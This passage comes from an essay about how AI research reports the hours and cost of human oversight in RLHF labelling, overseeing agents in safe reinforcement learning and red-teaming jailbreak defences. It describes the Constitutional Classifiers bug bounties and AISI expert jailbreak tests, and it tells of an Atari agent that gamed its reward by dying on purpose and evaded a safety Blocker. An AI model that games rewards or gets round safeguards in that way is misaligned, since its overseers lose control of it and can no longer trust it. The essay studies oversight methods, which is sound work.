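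The score leaves out much of the oversight cost. Papers get credit for stating whether people were paid but not for stating how much, and the score doesn't cover time. As an example of comprehensive reporting, the researchers reprint passages from a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues on online attacks. These give the 14 annotators' ages, genders, nationalities and languages, and state that three people judged each of 15,000 comments, an average of about 3,200 judgements per person. The passages don't include how long the work took.

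In an earlier survey, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) sampled papers that apply machine learning in the life sciences, physical sciences, social sciences and humanities, and asked up to 15 questions about each. For some questions, "no information" was one of the most common answers. Their project built on a 2020 study of papers that trained models on Twitter data. Of the papers in that study with a new human-labelled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who the labellers were and 55% gave their number. None reported how much crowdworkers earned.

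The audit's 27.9% is not clear evidence of progress from that zero, because the two studies cover different fields and years. Neither study sampled RLHF papers specifically, and some of the best-known ones appeared outside the audit's six venues. We have to look at RLHF papers directly to learn what RLHF researchers disclose.

### An early paper that did count hours

Christiano and colleagues were unusually open about human time in 2017, probably because they wanted to show that learning from human preferences took little enough of it to be practical. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, though the introduction puts the lower end at 15 minutes. At 3 to 5 seconds each, the 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game would take between 4.6 and 7.6 hours, so the upper figure of 5 hours assumes fairly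 fast work.

Christiano and colleagues also explained why a count of comparisons is misleading. They asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds, while earlier researchers had used an agent's entire runs. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as those researchers, but used less than ten times as much human time.

Christiano and colleagues estimate in a footnote that about 5,000 labels took roughly 5 hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little, because computing already cost about as much as the feedback. But the minimum wage is an assumption, and the footnote doesn't give the contractors' actual pay. At $15 an hour, the labels would have cost $75, three times as much as the computing, and saving labels would have looked more worthwhile.

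The estimate also leaves out some of the work:

- The researchers themselves judged the clips for two of the robot tasks and for all the new behaviours, such as the backflip. An hour of their time costs more than the minimum wage.
- Training on an Atari game took about a day, and the system needed labels throughout, at a falling rate. If a contractor had to stay available all day to do five hours of judging, the paid time could be several times longer.

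Timing mattered for the results as well. One simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

The paper also shows why we can't estimate human work from simulated labels. The researchers repeated their experiments with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. In the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often worked only about as well as 3,300 from the program. Someone who relied on the simulation to plan would therefore need about two thirds more labels than expected. The researchers suggest that human error, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling may explain the gap.

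When later papers cited the human cost of an earlier method, they didn't always include the hours. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the cost of the 2017 method as "at least 5,500 human inputs" and adds that collecting them may take a long time. According to the original paper, that many inputs take about five hours, and its robot tasks needed only 700 comparisons each.

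### "Thousands of labeler hours"

When researchers applied the method to language models, the human work grew and their accounts of it became less exact. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports the number of labels used and says the total human work was "somewhat higher", but not by how much. The project also gave people test questions, which it used to find good workers but not for training, and it threw away data from workers who did badly.

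*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes a model trained to summarise Reddit posts using 64,832 human comparisons. The paper reports that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours" and a significant amount of researchers' time. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, each comparison took between 1.9 and 9.3 minutes. At an assumed $15 an hour, the labelling cost between $30,000 and $150,000. Many teams could probably afford the lower figure but not the higher one.

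A more precise count of hours would also make one of the paper's results more useful. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. If the full dataset took 3,000 hours, for example, then going from half the data to all of it took 1,500 hours for that 1.1%, and a developer could compare this with the price of training a larger model.

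In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model trained on human feedback beat the original Reddit summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate such summaries. But the first model's training used thousands of hours of paid judgement, while Reddit users had written the summaries for free. A fairer test would have spent a similar amount of labellers' time on writing better summaries to imitate. The researchers explain that they couldn't collect that baseline because their data collection was already so expensive.

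Ouyang and colleagues report a satisfaction survey answered by 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 labellers. Respondents mostly enjoyed the task and thought the pay was fair, although some found the work repetitive. Labellers who disliked the job may have been less likely to answer. A screenshot of the labelling software shows a running clock at 5 minutes and 39 seconds, so the tool could at least display time.

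### A recent dataset with 120,000 comparisons

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for training models that answer questions about images and videos. More than 50 annotators, supported by eight experts, spent two months producing over 120,000 comparisons for it.

The 120,000 comparisons come from annotators ranking several answers to each of about 30,000 questions, so they aren't all separate decisions. One ranking of four answers, for example, yields six pairs. But annotators also scored each answer for helpfulness, accuracy and ethics, and gave their reasons. If all the answers were equally bad, they wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they made a version with deliberate errors.

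The paper doesn't give the total hours, but we can estimate rough limits. The average time for a question with long answers is over 8 minutes in the main text and 6 minutes in an appendix, so the 9,575 such questions about images alone took about 960 to 1,280 hours. As an upper limit, 50 people working full-time for two months would have put in about 17,000 hours. If every question took 6 to 8 minutes, the total would be 3,000 to 4,000 hours, but short questions were probably quicker and some items had to be redone.

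Even by the lowest of these figures, label counts are a poor guide to hours. MM-RLHF has about 22 times as many comparisons as one of the 2017 Atari experiments, but took at least 190 times as many hours.

The two older papers in the table have more details about the labelling in their appendices, so "not in main text" doesn't mean the information is missing.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
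|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Reported: up to 5 per experiment | Partly reported: "thousands" | Partly reported: minutes per long question, no total |
| Number of people | Partly reported: four names "and other contractors" | Partly reported: thanks 36 contractors by name | Reported: over 50, plus 8 experts |
| Skill | Reported: contractors new to the tasks | Reported: training, and agreement with researchers | Partly reported: experts' background only |
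| Pay | Partly reported: assumes the minimum wage | Not in main text | Absent |
| Session length | Not in main text | Not in main text | Absent |
| Fatigue | Not in main text | Not in main text | Absent |

Three papers are too few to show how common these gaps are in RLHF research. But the last two rows matter for studying fatigue. Without session lengths, for instance, nobody can check whether distressed or tired labellers favour a particular kind of answer.

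Time per judgement isn't especially hard to record, and the *Skywork-Reward-V2* and *PERSONAJUDGE* projects both managed it.

### What skill means depends on why people are asked

Skill is harder to report than time because RLHF projects use labellers for different reasons. Coyne distinguishes three. Labellers can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. They can also have some authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public.

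What makes a good labeller depends on the labeller's role. If the aim is to extend the designers' judgement, the most useful figure is how often labellers agree with the designers. Stiennon and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which is about equal given the margins of error. If labellers provide evidence about medicine, readers need to know how much medical knowledge they have. If they represent the public, it matters how they were selected, and high agreement could be a sign that the group is too uniform.

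Coyne observes that technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none. This affects cost as well as ethics, because a hundred hours from people trained to imitate the designers can't replace a hundred hours from a representative sample, even at the same hourly rate.

Counting labels also means treating every answer as a real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without a stable opinion, particularly on abstract or value-laden questions. When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

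That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Removing people at random would also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that an annotator can be perfectly consistent while defining "helpful" differently from everyone else.

Finding out which answers to trust takes more human work. Researchers have to show people the same item in different sessions to test whether an opinion is stable, and ask equivalent questions in different words to test whether the wording matters. A project that repeats a tenth of its items pays for 10% more judgements but gets no more labelled items. If it then discards the least consistent annotators, it has also paid for judgements that the final count excludes. The more careful project therefore looks less efficient by the usual measure of cost per label.

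### How much human work AI feedback saves

Claims that AI feedback is cheaper usually rest on the price per label. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, for example, puts it at 67 cents for a person and 6 cents for a model. Those prices leave out setup, which can change the comparison considerably. If writing the prompts and building a human-labelled validation set cost $7,000, and human labelling needed no comparable preparation, AI feedback would become cheaper only after about 11,500 labels.

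| Number of comparisons | Human labels at 67 cents | AI labels at 6 cents, plus $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $6,700 | $7,600 |
| 64,832 (the size of the Reddit dataset) | $43,437 | $10,890 |
| 1,000,000 | $670,000 | $67,000 |

AI feedback is slightly more expensive than human labelling for the small dataset, four times cheaper for the medium one and ten times cheaper for the large one. At Lambert's more recent prices of roughly a dollar per human label and a cent per AI label, it would be cheaper even at 10,000 comparisons, costing $7,100 instead of $10,000. That is a saving of 29%, although the labels themselves are a hundred times cheaper. Human labelling has setup costs too, so only the difference between the two methods' setup costs matters.

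The $7,000 figure is invented, but the audit of language-processing papers has a real one of about that size. The researchers estimate that coding 72 tasks by hand cost €6,300 in staff time, or €87.50 per task. Having Gemini code the other 2,667 cost €8,300, or about €3.11 per task, which is 28 times cheaper. If we add the €6,300 to the model's side, because nobody could have trusted its codes without that check, it was 16 times cheaper. Coding those 2,667 tasks by hand at the same rate would have cost about €233,000. For a project with only 72 tasks, though, the check would have cost as much as doing the work by hand.

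This example involves extracting facts from papers, where there is usually a correct answer. Preferences are harder to validate, so a validation set for AI feedback may need more people per item. The developer might also need to rebuild the set when changing the principles.

Even this fairly detailed account leaves the hours unclear. According to an appendix, the professors contributed about 10 hours in total, while the postdocs, doctoral students and master's students "each contributed approximately 50 hours overall". That could mean 50 hours for each group, for a total of 160 hours at about €39 an hour, or 50 hours for each person, for a total of more than 500 hours at about €12 an hour. The first reading is much more plausible for academic staff, but readers need the cost figure to work that out.

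The €6,300 covers coding and settling disagreements. The researchers put no separate price on writing the model's instructions, which run to several pages and include a list of common mistakes to avoid. The comparison of human and model labels for German TikTok comments also gives no separate price for writing instructions. For Constitutional AI, the equivalent work is writing and revising principles.

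Zhang and colleagues argue that their task still needed people. They report that GPT-4o, a leading model when they built the dataset, did significantly worse than human experts at comparing answers. In one example, a geometry question didn't contain enough information to solve it. The human annotator pointed this out, but GPT-4o gave the top rank to an answer that attempted a solution anyway. However, the test scored models on how often they agreed with the project's own annotators, so the annotators' rankings were correct by definition. Current models are also much stronger than GPT-4o, so the result is stronger evidence that AI labels need checking than that they are still worse than human labels.

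Their reward model combined both kinds of labour. It learned to write a short critique of each answer before scoring it. Training on the annotators' own comments increased how often it got every comparison for a question right by about 5% over a version without critiques. The comments were accurate but brief, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them without adding new claims, and the improvement rose to 17%. The test contained only 170 pairs, so the smaller gain could be chance. If the larger gain is real, a few cents of machine assistance made the annotators' time considerably more valuable, which counting human or AI labels would not show.

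## Safe reinforcement learning: the hours spent watching an agent learn

An overseer's work is mostly watching the agent, so a count of blocked actions leaves most of that work out. In RLHF, a count of labels at least shows how many decisions people made.

### Two meanings of "cost"

In this literature, "cost" usually means the penalty for unsafe behaviour, so a paper can report cost in every table without mentioning how long anyone watched the agent. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the word both ways. Its introduction discusses a "cost function" that measures safety, and an appendix estimates the "human time-cost" of labelling. Readers can usually tell the two apart by the unit, since oversight is measured in hours or money and safety penalties in points or violations.

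*The Oversight Game* (2025) penalizes both safety violations and human oversight in one model. At each step, a simulated agent either acts alone or asks for help, and a simulated human either trusts the agent or oversees it. The penalty is 50 points for a safety violation and 0.1 points for each act of asking or overseeing, so one violation is as bad as 500 acts of overseeing. As the two players learned which areas were safe, their intervention rates fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The final rate would presumably change with the penalty for overseeing, which the researchers chose rather than derived from anyone's working time.

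### From a human overseer to an automatic one

Saunders and colleagues measured human time in their Atari experiments, where a person screened the agent's actions until the Blocker could take over. Two of the researchers did this screening for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. The team set the Blocker to block in doubtful cases, accepting some needless blocks to miss fewer catastrophes. It then oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at the game's usual speed.

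The researchers chose only dangers that a single well-timed action could avert, so the overseer didn't have to be good at the game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

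Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Saunders and colleagues also tried removing the overseer after the human phase and only penalising the agent for each catastrophe, but the catastrophes never stopped. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting the penalty and had to cause more catastrophes to relearn it, so the Blocker has to stay on permanently.

Road Runner was harder because its dangers are more varied and because the agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the Blocker worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it, and the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell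 from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Those 20 minutes were very well spent compared with the 4.5 hours of watching, but a report that counted only watching time would omit them. They also don't include the time the researchers spent looking through videos to find out what had gone wrong.

One Blocker can protect many agents. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with different designs, including one that had been rewarded in earlier training for entering the forbidden zone. The hours of watching therefore don't grow with the number of agents a developer trains on the same task.

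### Why rare dangers take so long to watch for

The time a person spends watching is the number of observations multiplied by the time each one takes. The Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophes to learn from, and the person has to sit through all the safe observations in between. Saunders and colleagues therefore split the number of observations into two factors:

human time = time per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

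An attempted catastrophe counts as a catastrophe here even if the person blocks it, because the Blocker can learn from it. The first two rows of the table use invented numbers, and the rest use the figures for Pong.

| Case | Seconds per judgement | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent danger | 0.5 | 100 | 500 | 7 |
| Rare danger | 0.5 | 10,000 | 500 | 694 |
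| Pong, with a new agent | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 |
| Pong, with an agent that is already careful | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 2,667 |

The Blocker learns from 500 examples in each of the first two rows. But when the danger is a hundred times rarer, the person has to watch for more than 17 working weeks instead of one day. Attention tends to decline during long watches, so the longer job would also need breaks or several overseers.

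The last row is an extrapolation by Saunders and colleagues. At first, the Pong agent tried catastrophic actions all the time, so examples were quick to collect. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the agent had been that careful from the start, they estimate that collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. That assumes someone watches around the clock. At 40 hours a week, it would take about 67 weeks.

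An agent that starts out safer can greatly increase the human time needed to build a reliable Blocker, because it produces fewer examples of danger. Faster learning has mixed effects, since the agent reaches new dangers sooner but also stops producing examples of the old ones sooner.

Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent can die by walking off ledges. They estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that watching them would take at least a year. At the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong, watching that many frames would take two and a half years without a break. They concluded that their version of the method wouldn't scale to such games.

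One of their proposed remedies is to use agents that seek out danger early, which reduces the number of safe observations per catastrophe. Another is to let the person take a break while the agent is far from danger. But then a program has to call the person back in time without missing any new kind of danger, which is much the same problem the Blocker has.

### How a later method got down to 0.1 seconds per judgement

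Xu and colleagues had the agent learn a model of its environment. Before the agent acts, the system uses this model to simulate the next several steps, and a Blocker checks them for danger. If the Blocker finds any, a planning program substitutes a safer action. This helps when the agent has to react early, as with a puck that can't brake quickly enough once it is near an obstacle.

Looking ahead also makes the human's job easier, because the model predicts which actions lead to the obstacle and the person only has to mark the obstacle itself as unsafe. Xu and colleagues put the time per judgement at about 0.1 seconds. The human phase lasted about 3 hours for the puck and for a simulated robot arm, and about 5 hours for a simulated four-legged robot.

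They also made catastrophes more frequent during the human phase by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle and by hiding the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent wouldn't learn to stay away too soon. Both choices are sensible in a simulation, but starting a real car near the obstacle would create the risk that the overseer is there to prevent.

The figure of 0.1 seconds also needs some caution. At that rate, 3 hours of work contains 108,000 judgements, and Saunders and colleagues had treated 0.1 seconds as a lower limit for human judgement. The overseer was probably watching continuous movement and marking the moments of contact, rather than making ten separate decisions a second. If each judgement had taken 0.8 seconds, as in Pong, the same judgements would have taken 24 hours for the puck and 40 for the four-legged robot.

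Xu and colleagues gave their own system and their adaptation of the 2017 method the same Blocker, so neither needed more labelling and the comparison is fair in terms of human work. Their own system, which looks ahead, prevented far more of the catastrophes that require an early reaction.

### Robots: time in control and time on watch

Much of the recent work on human intervention is about robots. A person watches the robot practise and takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or is about to fail, and the robot learns from the corrections. This work often aims to speed up learning as much as to make it safe. A common baseline is HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which reached a 100% success rate on nearly all its tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

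These papers mostly measure human work by the intervention rate, the share of the robot's steps that a person controlled. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), this rate stayed below 20% on all tasks and fell to 0–3% near the end of training. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than with earlier methods.

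Their successor system, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), cuts human control much further by letting an automatic agent choose when to correct the robot. People controlled 0.77% of steps on average, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. The longest training run, in which the robot learned to move a ring, took 131 minutes, and people controlled 0.30% of its steps, or about 24 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate for the same task, they would have controlled the robot for 51 minutes.

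But a human override remained available as a safety measure. If someone had to be ready to use it throughout, each method required 131 minutes of watching. The intervention rate also excludes any work to prepare the automatic help. That help included a program that followed a plan for each task, and without it the success rate fell to zero on both tasks that Lin and colleagues tested.

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) call the need for constant vigilance a "human bottleneck" and present AutoSERL, a system designed to work without a person in the loop. When Lin and colleagues tried AutoSERL on their own five tasks, people still had to control 14.29% of the steps, and a third of the steps in towel folding.

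Counting takeovers can give a different impression from counting steps. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. Their method needed 53% fewer takeovers than the baseline (17 against 36), but the share of steps under human control was only 28% lower (18.1% against 25.2%), because each takeover lasted longer.

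Both measures also depend on the operator. In *I3L* (2026), three people trained a robot to hang up mugs. In the first round, one controlled 34.6% of the steps and the other two about 16% each. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices stepped in early, while more experienced people waited until the robot met an obstacle. A method can therefore seem to need more oversight just because a cautious person tested it.

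Some researchers try to control for this. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning* used one trained operator, who didn't know which method was running. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also used a single operator and set rules for when to intervene, although it concedes that nobody could follow them strictly. Under one rule, the operator doesn't intervene when the robot goes badly off course, but lets it explore until time runs out. The intervention rate doesn't include that time, even though the operator is still working.

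Time is a better measure of watching, and some papers report it. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports training time alongside the intervention rate, and its method reduced average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) gave every online method 3 hours of real time, with a person supervising a simulated robot, and uses those hours as a proxy for the burden of supervision. It also calculates how long the person was in control from the number of takeover steps.

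Even training time can be much shorter than the operator's working time. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) timed one session in which a robot threaded a cable through clips. The session took 5.2 hours but produced 104 minutes of recorded robot movement, because the recording leaves out the time spent placing objects and resetting the robot. Over the whole cable task, people controlled the robot for about 2 hours, including full demonstrations, and the recordings of training episodes lasted about 4 hours. If the ratio from the timed session held throughout, the operator worked for about 12 hours, not counting the tests. Of these three figures for the same training, the 2 hours of human control is the closest to an intervention rate.

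Ankile and colleagues also found that earlier papers on two well-known systems, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, show the intervention rate only as a curve over training. Neither paper gives the number of interventions or the total time under human control for any task.

### What a simulated overseer hides

Many researchers replace the human overseer with a program in at least some of their experiments. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) used both trained networks and people as overseers. In *GAINS* (2026), people decided when to intervene and a trained program supplied the correction.

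A simulated overseer can judge every action instantly, but Saunders and colleagues had to slow the games down so that a person could keep up. A simulated overseer also doesn't get tired, so an experiment that uses one can't show whether a method still works when a person is in the third hour of a shift.

Simulated overseers also tend to intervene at different moments from people. A common design steps in as soon as the robot chooses a poor action. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared this with eight people supervising simulated robots, who usually waited until the robot had stopped making progress. After their corrections, the robot needed on average about three times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best available action, and 30% of the corrections moved it further from its goal.

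These differences can change which method ranks first. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods under several simulated overseers and under four real people. A method that copies the human's corrections did well under the simulated overseer that reacted to poor actions, but less well when real people supplied the corrections. The researchers also built a simulated overseer that waits for progress to stall and gives imperfect help. All six methods ranked in the same order under this overseer as under the real people.

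That is encouraging, but the human ranking comes from only two tasks. The new overseer still predicts individual decisions poorly. When it predicted an intervention in data it hadn't seen, a person had intervened only 17.5% of the time. It is also as likely to intervene at the end of a session as at the start, so it can't show the effects of fatigue.

Simulated overseers are still useful because comparing methods with a human overseer would take so long. If a robot takes ten steps a second and each training run lasts 100,000 steps, one run takes 2.8 hours. Comparing six methods on three tasks, with three runs each, would take a person 150 hours of watching. Most of that is research labour, because a company that had already chosen a method would need only one run per task. But the 2.8 hours for each of those runs are operating labour, and the company can't learn from a simulation whether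 a real person could do the job in that time.

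## Red teaming: human effort is part of the result

If an agent causes no catastrophes while it learns, that is a good result whether a person watched it for two hours or twenty. But the best possible result of red teaming is that nobody found a serious weakness, which means little unless we know how hard people looked. The hours spent looking are therefore part of the finding, as well as a measure of the effort the test took.

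### What a failed search can tell us

Suppose two companies each announce that testers found no serious weakness in their chatbot. Company A's testers worked for 10 hours and company B's for 1,000. If testers find a weakness once every 100 hours on average, A's testers will find nothing about 90% of the time, even though the weaknesses are there. B's testers will almost certainly find something. When finds arrive at a steady rate,

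P(no find in h hours) = exp(−rate × h)

If we set this probability to 5%, we find that after h hours without a find, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/h. Company B can rule out rates above one find per 333 hours, while company A can rule out only rates above one per 3.3 hours.

The rule assumes that every hour of searching is equally productive, which is rarely true. An expert usually finds more in an hour than a beginner does, and one person who spends 50 hours on a system may find things that 50 people with an hour each would miss. The rule is therefore a rough guide to what similar testers working in the same way would find.

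### How Anthropic estimated 4,720 hours

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all the harmful requests in a field, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence against universal jailbreaks. The defence uses classifiers, which are models that screen prompts and replies. Another model writes their training examples from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

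The researchers ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had some experience of jailbreaking. They estimate that 183 actively participated. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When the researchers required similar detail, no participant got more than six answers, even across several reports. One report had seemed to show a complete success, but the researchers traced it to a fault in how they had deployed the classifiers.

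The server logs show when each participant sent a query but not how long they spent thinking about it. The researchers therefore divided time into blocks of equal length and counted a participant as working throughout any block with at least one query:

hours = number of active blocks × length of a block

The estimated hours depend heavily on the block length. If someone sends queries at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:50, ten-minute blocks give 20 minutes of work, while half-hour blocks give an hour. Sharma and colleagues chose the length that best reproduced the total hours 69 participants reported in a survey, then applied it to everyone. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,241 to 7,417. In their abstract, they cautiously report "over 3,000" hours.

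The interval is wide because the method didn't predict very well. The researchers repeatedly fitted the block length to 45 of the survey respondents and used it to predict the total for the other 24. An interval that should have contained the right answer 99.9% of the time contained it only 90% of the time, so they widened their final interval to match.

Even the wide interval doesn't account for people misreporting their hours, because both the fitting and the checking treat the survey answers as correct. If all 69 people overstated their hours by 20%, the estimate would be roughly 20% too high and the check wouldn't reveal it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the total for this reason, although they told respondents that the $50 survey payment didn't depend on the hours reported. People who answer surveys may also work differently from people who don't.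 Automated queries seem to be a smaller problem, since excluding traffic too fast for a person to have typed changed the estimate by less than 150 hours.

By the rule above, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out a rate higher than one per 1,570 hours. At the ends of the interval, the limit is one per 1,080 hours or one per 2,470 hours, so the result is informative despite the uncertainty about the hours.

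However, the result applies to a system that few people would want to use. The tested version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a chatbot that refused everything would survive any amount of red teaming. Some of the participants' effort also went into optimising for the language model that graded their answers, which didn't necessarily test the safeguard. Many of the high scores greatly overstated how useful the answers would have been to an attacker.

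The payout is a poor measure of the human effort. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour ($13 to $29 across the interval). A bounty pays mainly for success, so the company got most of the unsuccessful searching for free. Someone who knew only the payout and assumed a specialist's rate of $100 an hour would infer 950 hours, a fifth of the estimate. The payout also excludes the time staff spent screening applicants and checking reports.

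### The 2026 successor counts queries

Researchers have often measured red teaming by the number of attempts. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* with a dataset of 38,961 attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses attempts for its main comparison. It reports how many serious weaknesses participants found per thousand queries, because its four systems received very different amounts of testing.

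There were eight target questions this time. A serious weakness is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The first system has separate classifiers for prompts and replies, as in 2025. The second has one classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. The third adds a classifier that uses little compute to select which conversations the more compute-intensive one should check, and the fourth makes that initial selection from the guarded model's internal activations.

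| System | Guarded model | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4, at half detail |
| Combined classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1, at half detail |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | None at similar detail |
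| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | None at half detail |

The production version looks nearly four times as robust as the first system, but this comparison depends on a single find. If the two systems were equally weak, the production version would still have one find or none about 15% of the time by chance.

Queries are also a doubtful measure of human effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from activity logs, counted in five-minute blocks, that people spent 1,736 hours on the production version. They averaged 114 queries an hour, or one every 32 seconds. Some participants probably had software send queries for them. If a script sends 1,000 slight variations of a failed attempt, the number of weaknesses found per query falls, even though the system is no safer.

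This effect may have come from a change in the programme. For the last two systems, sending queries no longer used up participants' credits, so they had less reason to limit them. Other changes had the opposite effect. The top reward rose to $35,000, universal attacks earned more than before, and participants received sample questions with their scoring guides. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions. We can't tell what the net effect was, so the fairest comparison is between the first two systems, which people tested under the same protocol. Even those two systems guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more.

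Red teamers found one serious weakness in the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Because they found only one, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is wide, from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours, and it doesn't account for errors in the estimate of hours.

The two papers' figures can't show whether this system is harder to break than the 2025 prototype, even allowing for how rarely the newer one refuses, because the two programmes differed in their questions, rewards, guarded models and help for participants. The newer production version is clearly far more usable, since it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic while the prototype refused 44%. A direct test of which is harder to break would give both systems to comparable people for the same number of hours, with the same questions and rewards.

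The testers' skill also matters. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that made the two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote does not include how many hours those experts spent. A developer who saw only the bounty results would have overestimated the protection against a skilled attacker.

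### Time to the first success is not total effort

The one person who found a serious weakness in the production version reported 30 hours of work. The total for everyone, including those who tried and failed, was 1,736 hours, 58 times as much. Both numbers are useful. If a company published only the times of its successful attackers, readers would think its system easier to break than it is. Readers who saw only the total might wrongly assume that one person would need 1,736 hours.

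When nobody succeeds, we know only that the first success would take longer than the time people spent. Statisticians call such observations censored, and averaging only the successes leaves them out. Cunningham and colleagues report that universal jailbreaks for the first system took 27 hours on average, but that average covers only the four that participants found and excludes everyone who spent 50 hours and gave up.

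The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own experts to measure time to first success. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public universal jailbreak to the older system, while the newer one took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The safeguards had clearly improved, but AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

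Even for one system, a single time can be misleading. Those tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of AISI contrasted about 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. If a developer published only the first figure, it would be accurate for only a small part of the system.

AISI's experts also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes the result: AISI "found a universal jailbreak with six hours of expert red teaming." The six-hour figure is much more informative than a statement that experts tested the model, but it doesn't show whether one person worked for six hours or three people worked for two hours each. It also doesn't show how much time went into preparation, such as learning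 from attacks on earlier models.

The six-hour figure also applies to a version that OpenAI later changed. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, and that its own external testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. Finding the next attack might take six minutes or six weeks, and red teamers would have to search again to find out. Unlike an answer key, which researchers write once and reuse, red teaming takes new human effort each time the system changes.

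### Days of access are not hours of work

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, often state how long outsiders had access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack list by miclchen, collects these periods. An AI model compiled the list and a person spot-checked the entries, so it is more reliable for the overall pattern than for any one figure.

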